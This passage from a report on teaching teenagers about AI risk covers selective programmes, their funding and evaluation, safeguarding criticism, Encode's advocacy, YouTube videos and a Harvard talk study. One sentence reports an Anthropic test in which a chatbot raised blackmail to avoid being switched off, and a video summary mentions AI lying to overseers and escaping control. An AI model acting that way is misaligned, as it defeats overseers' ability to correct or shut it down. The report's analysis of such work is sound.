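| SPARC | Talented high school students at a two-week camp | The camp mainly teaches quantitative and applied reasoning |
| Atlas Fellowship | Scholarship winners at an 11-day summer programme | One of several global challenges to analyse, with poverty and economic reform |
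| Non-Trivial | Online participants aged 14 to 20 | A possible subject for a student's own research project |
| Leaf | Online participants, mostly 16 or 17 in its early years | The subject of one course, with others on mathematics and history |

The details about Atlas come from a copy of the Atlas Fellowship website, which also says the organisers hoped fellows would discover important problems that had not occurred to the organisers.

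None of the five taught only about AI, but some put more weight on it than the table suggests. In a 2023 job advertisement, Non-Trivial wrote that it wanted to build a community to work on the most urgent global problems, which in its view were existential risks such as advanced AI. In its review a year later, it instead emphasised research on a topic that interests the student. Students who choose their own topic can still be influenced by mentors who think AI is the most urgent problem, or by prizes such as Non-Trivial's for AI governance. A member of the team that won that prize, whose project was on information security at AI companies, wrote that the fellowship had shifted their plans from cybersecurity and finance to AI safety "or whatever's high impact".

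In early 2024, Leaf offered three courses for teenagers, *Dilemmas and Dangers in AI*, *The Mathematics of Morality* and *History to Shape History*, and received 1,563 applications in total. Leaf reports that the mathematics course had five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course, which works out at roughly 1,200 for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history. A course based on a school subject can therefore reach many teenagers who would not have applied for one on AI risk.

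Of the fellows who did take the AI course, 68% signed up for a follow-up course, such as an adaptation of a well-known course on AI safety, compared with 32% of those on the other two courses. The sign-up figures can't show whether the AI course inspired them or attracted people who were already interested.

There is little evidence on whether such lessons frighten students. Low and colleagues mention that many students thought human extinction far more likely than experts did, so discussing the topic was probably more reassuring than disturbing. This was an impression from the classroom, and the project did not measure students' fear before and after.

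### Who pays

Most of the money first came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). The Open Philanthropy team that recruits people to work on the long-term future committed about $17 million in 2019 and $60 million in 2021, mostly for other kinds of outreach. Zabel wrote in March 2022, in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, that the team expected to spend more time on projects for high school students.

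That month Open Philanthropy granted $5 million to the new Atlas Fellowship. The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave another $5 million, according to the forum page *Atlas Fellowship*. FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million, then another $2 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)*. Seven months later Atlas, to which the two funders had granted $13.8 million in total, announced that it was closing the fellowship.

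In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. It said that its leaders were overstretched and that the decision was not a judgement on the grantees' work. It didn't list the areas, but Non-Trivial said they included high school programmes. Non-Trivial expected to be short of about $360,000 for 2025 and $1 million for 2026. SPARC received a final $180,000 in August 2024, which Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* calls an "exit grant".

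The withdrawal doesn't seem to have followed a poor evaluation. Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said publicly that the programme met the foundation's standard for cost-effectiveness and that they would like someone to fund it. In a forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that every area took some of his energy as well as his money, and that the energy was harder to spare when he lacked conviction. His example was insect welfare.

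By 2026 Non-Trivial had become part of Leaf's American charity, though the two still ran separate programmes. Their new main funder is Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic organisation that has promised several years of support. Parents have also become a larger source of income. They gave Leaf £5,600 in early 2024, and in 2026 they paid $104,000 for its winter and summer courses, on a sliding scale that let about 40% of the winter students attend free. These fees more than covered the two courses' direct costs of about $75,000, but not all of Leaf's general running costs.

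Parents' fees make Leaf's courses less dependent on one foundation, but may also change what the courses teach. Paying parents are probably more interested in university applications than in AI safety, so Leaf has a reason to offer more courses like *The Mathematics of Morality*.

### The 2024 and 2026 reviews

The table shows the selective programmes that Non-Trivial and Leaf ran in 2026. The figures marked "about" come from multiplying applicants by the acceptance rate.

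| Programme | Applicants | Accepted | Completed | Likelihood to recommend (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Trivial, research foundations | 3,823 | 532 | 417 | 8.8 |
| Non-Trivial, fellowship | – | 137 | 125 | 9.2 |
| Leaf, winter | 3,901 | About 437 | 320 | 8.6 |
| Leaf, summer | 3,580 | About 483 | 364 | 8.7 |

Leaf's completion rates in winter and summer were almost the same, at about 73% and 75% of everyone accepted. The rates of 87% for winter and 76% for summer are not directly comparable, because the winter figure counts only students who enrolled.

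Non-Trivial's two programmes cost about $300,000, or roughly $550 per completion. Leaf spent about $110 in direct costs for each student who earned a certificate. Google's grants for Experience AI allow $4 to $8 per student. A selective programme therefore has to influence each student far more to be worth the money. Its supporters believe it can, because one exceptional researcher might achieve more than hundreds of people who remember a good lesson.

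Participants' ratings were just as high in 2024, when 132 fellows gave Non-Trivial an average of 9.0 for likelihood to recommend and 9.2 for helping them think about how to make a difference. But such ratings may not distinguish a good course from an average one. Leaf put much less effort into its 2024 AI course than into its other two, and students still rated all three highly.

Non-Trivial also surveyed 176 former fellows and 278 finalists about its impact in 2024, and 164 of them (36%) replied. If half of those who replied had changed their career plans, the true share among all 454 could be anywhere from 18% to 82%, depending on how many of the others had done the same. People who felt that the programme had changed their lives were probably more likely to reply, so the true share would tend to be lower than the survey figure.

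Non-Trivial acknowledges that it is too early to judge participants' direct contributions, because they usually need several years before they can work on these problems. It therefore also reports on their ability. The 2024 fellows who gave a score on the SAT, the American university admissions test, averaged 1558 out of 1600, slightly above the Harvard average. This average reflects whom Non-Trivial selected rather than what it taught them, since most of them would have had high scores without the programme.

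### What people in the field say about an early start

Open Philanthropy based its grants partly on a survey it ran in late 2020. It invited people whom it or its advisers considered likely to do valuable work on the long-term future, including on AI risk, and 217 replied. The median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20. Of those who gave an age, 27% were 18 or younger at the time, and 9% were 16 or younger.

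Many respondents wished they had heard of the ideas sooner. On average, respondents said the best age to encounter them was about 16, mostly because they would have liked to choose their degree with the ideas in mind. Only five, or about 3%, wished they had heard of them later. Several respondents said that SPARC and ESPR had helped them. Open Philanthropy considered the answers meaningful evidence for high school outreach, though it recognised that people may misremember their younger selves as more receptive than they were.

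A bigger problem is that the survey covered almost only success stories, as Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Suppose 200 people work in the field, of whom 50 first heard about it at school and 150 heard later. If 1,000 people heard about it at school and 3,000 heard later, then 5% of each group went into the field. But if 5,000 heard at school, only 1% of that group did. The survey results would be identical in both cases. Teenagers whom a camp bored or upset would not have been invited to take the survey.

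The survey does not support ordinary school lessons as a route into the field. About 4% of respondents first met the ideas in a class, and all but one of those classes were at university. University groups also received 65% to 75% of the credit respondents gave to local and student groups for helping them. But this doesn't show that school lessons would fail, since hardly any schools taught the subject when respondents were teenagers.

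### Whether the programmes change careers

Non-Trivial and Leaf have tracked what more than 500 recent alumni went on to do. They count over 40 alumni with a post at an effective altruism or AI safety organisation. If those 40 are all among the 500, which the review implies but doesn't state, about 8% of the tracked alumni have such a post.

The 40 include research fellows and students who help run university groups, so many of them don't have a permanent job in the field. Some of the organisations work on pandemics, food security or charitable giving instead of AI. The rate among all alumni could also be much lower, because over 1,000 students completed the selective programmes in 2026 alone, and people with impressive posts are easier to trace than those who lost interest.

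Even if the 8% figure were reliable, it would be weak evidence of the programmes' effect, because the students chose to apply and the organisers then picked the strongest applicants. The students Non-Trivial accepted in 2026 had all applied to a programme about solving global problems, and their median score on a puzzle test was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults. The programmes made no difference if 8% of such teenagers would have ended up in similar posts anyway, but they account for half of the posts if only 4% would have.

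One way to test whether a programme leads people into relevant jobs is to compare applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 80. Applicants who scored 95 and 60 probably differ in ability, but the difference between 80 and 79 may be due to one lucky answer. If 8% of those just above the cutoff later had relevant jobs, compared with 4% of those just below it, the programme would be the most likely explanation.

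In 2023 Leaf ran a residential course called the Changemakers Fellowship, which drew 755 applicants. Three months later, Leaf and the researcher Michael Noetel compared accepted applicants with those Leaf had narrowly rejected, adjusting for other differences between them. They found some positive changes, but fewer than Leaf had expected for the cost, and Leaf called the results disappointing.

Leaf deserves credit for running the comparison and, in response, shifting its priority from residential courses to cheaper online ones. In 2024 most of the online fellows said they had changed their career plans, but self-reports like this need to be checked against a comparison group. Three months is also too short to see what careers they start.

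A study of careers would need many more people, because few applicants end up in such posts. If true rates of 8% and 4% produced exactly eight people out of 100 in one group and four out of 100 in the other, the gap would prove little. Two groups with the same underlying rate of 6% would differ by at least four people about three times in ten. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is

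n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The middle bracket accounts for chance variation in each group's result. With 550 people in each group, the expected counts are 44 in one group and 22 in the other. If the true rates were 8% and 6%, each group would need about 2,550 people.

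Non-Trivial and Leaf have enough applicants for a study to detect the larger effect, but only if it combines several years. In 2026 they accepted about 1,450 people for the three programmes whose applicant numbers they report. The lowest-scoring 550 would be more than a third of these, and many would be well above the admission cutoff. Over four years with similar numbers, 550 would be about a tenth of those accepted. An analysis that also allowed for careers improving steadily with test scores would need still more people. If only 36% replied, as in the 2024 survey, researchers would have to contact about 1,530 people in each group, though they could fill some gaps from public career profiles.

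Rejected applicants may also get part of the programme. Leaf invites all of them to take a free course on their own, and 1,127 people completed one this way in 2026. A question on the application forms has brought 80,000 Hours and five other organisations more than 15,000 newsletter subscriptions. Teenagers whom Leaf rejects can also apply to Non-Trivial. If accepted and rejected applicants had similar careers, both courses might still have worked, with the free one almost as effective as the selective one.

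The comparison would also apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest might benefit more, because they can make better use of a mentor, or less, because they would have found the field on their own. A lottery could cover a wider range of applicants if, for example, the organisers accepted the top 300 outright and drew lots for the remaining places among the next 300. They would have less control over whom they admit, but the students admitted would probably be nearly as talented, since the organisers can't reliably tell these applicants apart.

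### Criticism and safeguards

Many of the sharpest worries about pressure on teenagers come from inside the movement. Leaf found anecdotal evidence that its 2022 residential course had overwhelmed some participants. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* warns that thinking about AI risk can disorient people, and that young people may be more vulnerable. It also describes people who stop doing maths for fun because they feel they should be learning about AI safety. A 16-year-old who hears that the world may depend on a few talented people, and that she is one of them, could easily feel guilty about studying anything else.

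Camps raise more serious concerns because adults and teenagers live in the same place. One commenter on the essay wrote that ESPR had failed to protect students from someone who later faced credible accusations of serious abuse. The commenter considered this a strong reason not to expand such work without proof that the organisers had learned from the failure.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports effective altruism groups and events, asks anyone planning a programme for high school students to register it, and offers them advice. CEA (2021) accepts that working with minors carries extra risks, but says these don't normally justify significantly changing, delaying or shrinking a project, which is hard to reconcile with the commenter's demand. CEA later added that it might be able to give less advice, so registering a programme doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked its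 staff.

Online courses avoid the particular dangers of a residential camp. Non-Trivial also has an anonymous reporting form, and it received no reports of harm from content, ideology or personal contact for its 2026 research course. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because students hoping for a fellowship or a reference may not want to complain, and those under subtle pressure may not recognise it.

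Another criticism is that the programmes recruit teenagers while appearing only to educate them. SHIC avoided the term "effective altruism" partly so that parents and teachers would not think it was recruiting for a movement. It admitted that this also made it harder for students to look up the ideas' origins. The 2020 essay suggested that younger people might be easier to "convert". Several commenters objected to the word, and one preferred to give people information so that they could make better decisions "by their own lights". The author replied that "convert" was a standard marketing term. Another commenter noted that the essay did not discuss what parents would think.

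Teenagers may be less easily led than either side assumes. One commenter, a student who promoted SHIC at a selective high school, found the pupils more sceptical than expected. Some eighth-graders asked whether buying less factory-farmed food would just lower its price and lead other people to buy more. But another commenter warned that good students often want to please adults and may sound enthusiastic about ideas they don't firmly hold.

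Critics of similar programmes at universities say the ideas are one-sided. In a 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru argued that the movement draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that both kinds of harm come from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended, and that others were neglecting the more speculative risks.

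Levine's reply works for some cases of bias. The health program that ranked patients by their medical spending did not measure illness as its designers had hoped, much as the cleaning robot did not keep the room clean. But the reply doesn't cover a surveillance system that does exactly what its owner wants. A course based only on unintended behaviour would leave out that kind of harm, which AI4K12's chart includes for pupils aged 11 to 14.

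The programmes are also openly elitist in their selection. More than half of the alumni who reported a university were at an Ivy League institution or one of the world's top ten. Only about 14% of Non-Trivial's 2024 fellows identified as Black, Hispanic, Native American or another group that is neither white nor Asian. Free places remove the barrier of cost, but selecting for the top 0.1% on puzzles will tend to favour teenagers whose schools and parents have trained them for such tests.

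Supporters answer that hard technical problems need exceptional people, and that those people will have more influence later. SHIC's staff, however, saw no clear link between a school's ranking and its students' interest in advanced workshops, though they had only a handful of attenders to judge by. They still thought that targeting elite schools could make sense, because those students would be better able to act on the ideas. This reasoning is about influence, and does not imply that students at elite schools care more about the problems or have better judgement about them.

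Leaf and Non-Trivial could partly answer the charge that they recruit students by showing in which direction students' views changed, and they may already have the data. In 2024 most of Leaf's online fellows said they had changed their views about the world's most important problems. If some arrived worried about AI and left wanting to work on malaria, and others did the reverse, the course was probably helping them think for themselves. If nearly everyone moved towards the organisers' priorities, either the arguments were very good or the students had heard only one side.

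## Campaigns, videos and talks about catastrophic risk

Campaigners, YouTube creators and authors can reach millions of people who would never apply to a selective programme. They discuss loss of control and extinction far more than most school lessons do, but they rarely know how old their audiences are. The published experiments on such messages seem to have tested only adults.

### How Encode moved from bail to catastrophe

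Encode, an American advocacy group, began as a campaign against biased algorithms. In 2020 Californians voted on whether to replace cash bail with risk assessment tools, programs that score how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Sneha Revanur, a 15-year-old from San Jose, had come across ProPublica's investigation of racial bias in similar software. She and 15 other teenagers published articles, arranged phone calls to voters and held events against the measure, according to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*.

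The measure lost by 13 percentage points. Its supporters had argued that algorithms would reduce racial bias. Its defeat left cash bail in place, which keeps some people in jail because they are poor. The vote would make a good classroom case because pupils would have to compare a program's errors with the unfairness of cash bail.

Revanur first presented the group as a movement for "algorithmic justice", the phrase she used in The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*. On her own website, she wrote that it confronted bias, discrimination and surveillance, and did not mention catastrophe. After ChatGPT came out, the group, then called Encode Justice, listed "potential catastrophic risk" on its site alongside disinformation and the erosion of democracy. It also warned that losing control of more powerful systems could have existential consequences. By 2026 the group had shortened its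 name to Encode and was warning on its home page that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode liberty and "even entirely escape human control".

Encode Justice argued that rival camps had created a "false choice" between current harms and emerging threats. It reasoned that young people have a stake in both the immediate and long-run effects of AI.

This argument is strongest where one remedy serves both purposes. For example, a law protecting employees who report any serious harm could expose a model that discriminates as well as one that helps people make weapons. The argument is weaker for the bail case. Illinois's SB 315, which Encode helped to pass, requires outside audits of safety practices at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Those audits would not cover a simple scoring program in a county court.

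Encode's 2026 site lists eight recent wins, none of which directly concerns biased algorithms. The closest is the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which could also have blocked state rules on bias. The other wins include a federal law against deepfake pornography and a US policy that launching a nuclear weapon must always require a positive action by the president.

### Encode's workshops and donors

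Encode Justice said it had reached more than 20,000 high school and college students with workshops based on its own curriculum. EFF (2024), a digital rights group, interviewed the leader of the North Carolina chapter, whose high school and college members had run workshops, written policy memos and campaigned on state and city laws. Encode Justice also led AI literacy workshops for underserved young people with Chicago Youth Centers.

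Encode doesn't seem to have published a test or survey of what students took away from any of this. The chapters may have had more effect on the students who ran them than on those who attended a workshop, but the organisers were also the keenest to begin with. Encode started as a teenagers' campaign but now works mainly as a professional lobby, and its 2026 home page lists new laws and a staff of ten, but no workshops or chapters.

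Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies, unlike Experience AI and the American teachers' academy, which both depend on the industry. According to InfluenceWatch's critical profile *Encode Justice*, the group's first funding came from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Its current donors include the Archewell and Heising-Simons foundations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Encode's donor list gives no dates, so it doesn't show whether money from people worried about catastrophe came before or after the change in message.

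### Videos and their sponsors

For about a decade, wealthy donors mostly funded work urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The turn to social media is recent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, drew 1.6 million views with a single paid collaboration with another YouTube channel, while the videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 in total in 2025 and early 2026.

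The table lists four explanatory videos. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs the AI in Context channel. The channel's view counts come from a later post in which 80,000 Hours introduced its third long video.

| Video | Who paid | Views | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt, *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* | Brilliant (sponsor) | – | Superintelligence as a possible end to human dominance |
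| SciShow, *We've Lost Control of AI* | ControlAI (sponsor) | 1.8 million | The danger of catastrophe from AI |
| AI in Context, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | 80,000 Hours | Over 10 million | AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress |
| AI in Context, on "MechaHitler" | 80,000 Hours | Over 3 million | How Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came to call itself by that name |

Kurzgesagt, an animation studio with a popular science channel, released *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* in 2024. According to VoiceTube's transcript, the video opens with the claim that humans rule Earth without competition but are about to create something that may change that. The narrator argues that intelligence is power and that humans took control because they exploited it the most. In the video's notes, the studio asks viewers whether they are scared of an AI takeover and offers them a "Survival Kit"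 from its shop.

The AI video's named sponsor was Brilliant, which sells online courses, but Kurzgesagt had also had large contracts with Open Philanthropy, for which advanced AI is a major concern. The first was worth $2.65 million over two years and covered videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy added $2.98 million for short videos on platforms such as TikTok. It also sponsored Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human on Earth*, and the studio told viewers so in that video. These contracts don't prove that the funder shaped the AI video, which appeared more than two years after the second one, but they do mean that the sponsor named on one video is a poor guide to who has supported a channel.

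SciShow's host, Hank Green, does not share his sponsor's view. In a statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he wrote that he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of opinions, and that he personally leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". In the sponsored episode, he read out a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. *Zebras all the way down*, on fromjason.xyz, points out that he left out the word "extinction", so viewers heard a milder statement than the one the experts had signed. Green may have wanted to avoid alarming people or repeating a claim he doubted.

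Other creators have made the message more alarming. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a possible way to stay switched on. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on another detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. People who scrolled past it would have seen only the more frightening word.

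Some videos explain the problem of control. In *RA x ControlAI video*, the script of a film by the animation channel Rational Animations, the narrator says that companies know how to make AI more powerful but not how to make it do what they want. Current checks work because people can still catch a system that lies to them, which may no longer be possible once AI is more capable than they are. The narrator adds that disaster is avoidable. 80,000 Hours felt its first two videos had addressed this argument only indirectly, so it set out the whole case in its third. Teenagers could learn from such videos what most school lessons leave out, but unlike school debaters, they would seldom hear an opponent reply.

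### What is known about viewers

None of these channels seems to have published its viewers' ages, although YouTube gives channel owners estimates. Many viewers of science videos are probably teenagers, but public figures don't show whether they make up 5% of the audience or 40%.

In an unusually open review of its first two AI in Context videos, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed behaviour. It did have detailed figures on viewing time. By December 2025, people had watched the first video for 1.4 million hours, an average of about nine minutes per view. The video had cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched.

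The charity guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The 1.4 million hours watched were therefore worth from about 470,000 hours of reading to fewer than 5,000, and each equivalent hour of reading cost between 34 cents and $34. The range is a hundredfold entirely because the charity didn't know what viewers do next.

80,000 Hours could narrow the range with an experiment. It announced the first video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers. It could tell a random half of them about the next video two months before the rest, and compare how many people in each half apply for career advice in that time. The result would hold for people who already read a careers newsletter, but not for a 15-year-old who finds the video by chance.

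Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by multiplying minutes watched by weights for audience quality, how well the video conveyed its message, and how far the evaluator agreed with that message. Viewers at a pivotal point in their careers count for more, which gives funders a reason to value students. But the weights are matters of judgement. Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, got an audience score of 12 and Rational Animations got 4, largely because people in the field named Miles first and a few credited him with influencing their careers. This evidence leaves out viewers who didn't enter the field. One creator also objected that errors in the data had cut his score from 389 minutes per dollar to 18.

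ControlAI has better evidence that people took action. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the US and UK used its tools to contact lawmakers, sending over 160,000 messages. Even if all of them had come from its two most-watched collaborations, which had a combined 3.4 million views, that would be fewer than one person per 100 views. Many probably came from elsewhere, since the group also has a mailing list of over 200,000. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers persuaded about five to ten members of Parliament, while ControlAI's direct briefings account for most of its 110 or more supporters there. None of these figures show how many of the people who contacted lawmakers were under 18.

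Some specialists in public persuasion doubt that extinction is the right message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this message has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Their paper, which includes a test of messages on 1,063 people, recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Spartz's "murder" title doesn't refute this, because clicking on it doesn't show that someone is committed to the cause.

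Videos about catastrophic risk may frighten viewers without giving them anything to do about it, which is a concern especially with young people. When 80,000 Hours launched the channel, one commenter felt that "there's nothing I can do" and thought YouTube's younger audience would make this worse. 80,000 Hours wants viewers to act on what they have learned, but says it isn't sure what to ask of them.

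### A talk at Harvard

The most detailed study of a public event on catastrophic AI risk covers a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

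Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys with responses that the researchers could match.

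The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table shows whose estimates changed, with the paper's percentages converted into numbers of people. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before and whose estimate also rose.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
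| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up, and 35 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 29 heads only about once in 17,000 tries. For the people who knew a little, the paper gives odds of 512 to 1 (2⁹) in favour of a real upward shift, because nine moved up and none moved down. The fall among the experts rests on only two people and could easily be chance.

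The size of the change is less certain than its direction because the answers are grouped into ranges. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would move into the next range and count as rising by 20 points, while someone who went from 41% to 59% would count as not moving. The ranges also explain why the reported median rose from 50% to 70% when the average rose by only about six points. The middle person's answer had moved up by one range.

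The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. AI researchers who answered a similar question about extinction or disempowerment in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, though they were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Self-selection alone can't explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later, but people who choose such a talk may be more likely than others to find it convincing.

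Other explanations are possible. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and listeners may have given the answer they thought he wanted, even anonymously. The researchers asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, so people impressed by it may have underestimated how much they had known before. The study had no comparison group. It also had no follow-up, so the rise could have faded within a week.

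The study's participants were also mostly older. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates and nine were graduate students or postdocs, and there were as many retired people as students and postdocs combined. With so few undergraduates, the result can't show how even Harvard's own students would react.

Other studies of short arguments give mixed results. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Wilson had 100 Americans spend about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. Wilson calls this a definitive finding that such concern is easy to influence, but he asked people to judge their own change instead of measuring it, gave nobody a neutral text, and recruited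 20 of the participants from friends and family.

Even a real change of belief may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, on whether chatbots could change people's attitudes or get them to act, for example by signing a real petition or giving money to charity. The chatbots did both, but the researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. The experiments tested chatbots rather than lectures, and signing a petition is much easier than changing a career. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat the six-point rise in the Harvard audience's risk estimates as a forecast of what they will do.

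### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics of these campaigns are more concerned that they distract from AI's present risks than that they might not work. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Critics also say that focusing on future systems benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from the products they already sell.

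*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 American and British adults. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three of the groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read none. Everyone then rated the different risks.

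The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated it as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the same adjustment. The third experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11, which could be chance. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 would be surprising. There is therefore good evidence that reading such headlines doesn't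 greatly reduce concern about present harms, but it doesn't rule out a small reduction.

The impact ratings are also hard to interpret because people rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. Taken literally, this would mean human extinction matters no more than biased software. Some people may instead have been rating how seriously they took the scenario.

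The experiments also test only one version of the critics' claim, that worrying more about one danger makes a person worry less about another. People can worry about both, but teaching time is limited, so a new lesson on extinction in a four-lesson course replaces a quarter of the teaching. Money, newspaper space and campaigners' working hours are limited too. Encode's recent record fits the idea that work on catastrophic risk can displace work on bias within an organisation, although Encode may simply have pursued the laws it had the best chance of passing. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

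The main school frameworks and courses have so far covered bias and omitted loss of control, so a teacher who adds one lesson on loss of control is unlikely to leave pupils ignorant of bias. The critics' worry that catastrophic risk will crowd out topics such as bias applies better to a teenager who learns about AI mostly from YouTube, where a sponsor can pay for a video on extinction and nobody is responsible for covering other AI risks.

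### Applying adult results to teenagers

Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website that accepts only adults, and newer persuasion studies such as the one by Hackenburg and colleagues don't supply the missing evidence on teenagers. Adult results are most useful as evidence against sweeping claims, such as the claim that people who worry more about one AI risk must worry less about another. If thousands of adults can become more worried about catastrophe and stay worried about bias, that claim is wrong for adults, and there is no obvious reason why it would be right for 16-year-olds.

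These findings are a much weaker guide to how strongly teenagers would react. At Harvard, the people who knew least changed their views most, but they had chosen to spend an evening hearing the argument. Pupils in a compulsory lesson, who may know even less, would not necessarily change their views more. Many children have also seen AI takeover in films long before they hear a serious case for it. Some might dismiss the talk as science fiction, while others might accept it because a teacher chose the speaker.

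We can learn even less about distress from the adult studies. Kestin and Soares asked about probability, confidence and priorities, but an adult whose estimate rises from 50% to 70% may feel no more distressed. A 14-year-old who hears the same talk could lose sleep over it or soon forget it. Teenagers also have different ways to act on a new belief. Most can't vote or give much money, but they have yet to choose a degree, so an effect on careers might not appear for five years.

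A school study could answer some of these questions by randomly assigning classes to watch a video on loss of control or one on bias, then swapping the videos the following term so that every class saw both. Parents would need to know in advance, and some would refuse, probably including those whose children were already anxious. The results might then understate how upsetting the video on loss of control is.

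## What teenagers and students believe about AI risk, and their career plans

Polls reach ordinary teenagers whom studies of volunteers miss. In recent polls, American and British teenagers were more often hopeful or unworried about AI than afraid of it, while American adults under 30 were much more pessimistic. When young people describe their worries in their own words, they mostly mention jobs and weaker thinking skills. Few bring up losing control of AI, but nearly half of American teenagers said it concerned them when a pollster asked about it. There is far less evidence on how lessons affect these beliefs, or whether the beliefs change what students go on to do.

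### Teenagers and young adults

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives over the next 20 years, and 15% expected a negative one. They were less hopeful about its effect on society, which 31% expected to be positive and 26% negative.

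British teenagers seem fairly relaxed too. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 2,087 people aged 13 to 18 by the polling company Survation. It found that 66% were not worried about AI and 28% were. But 39% wanted a ban on AI tools for under-16s, so at least 11% supported a ban without being worried. Some may have wanted it only for younger children. Social media restrictions that would not apply to 16- to 18-year-olds were more popular with that age group (52%) than with 13- to 15-year-olds (39%).

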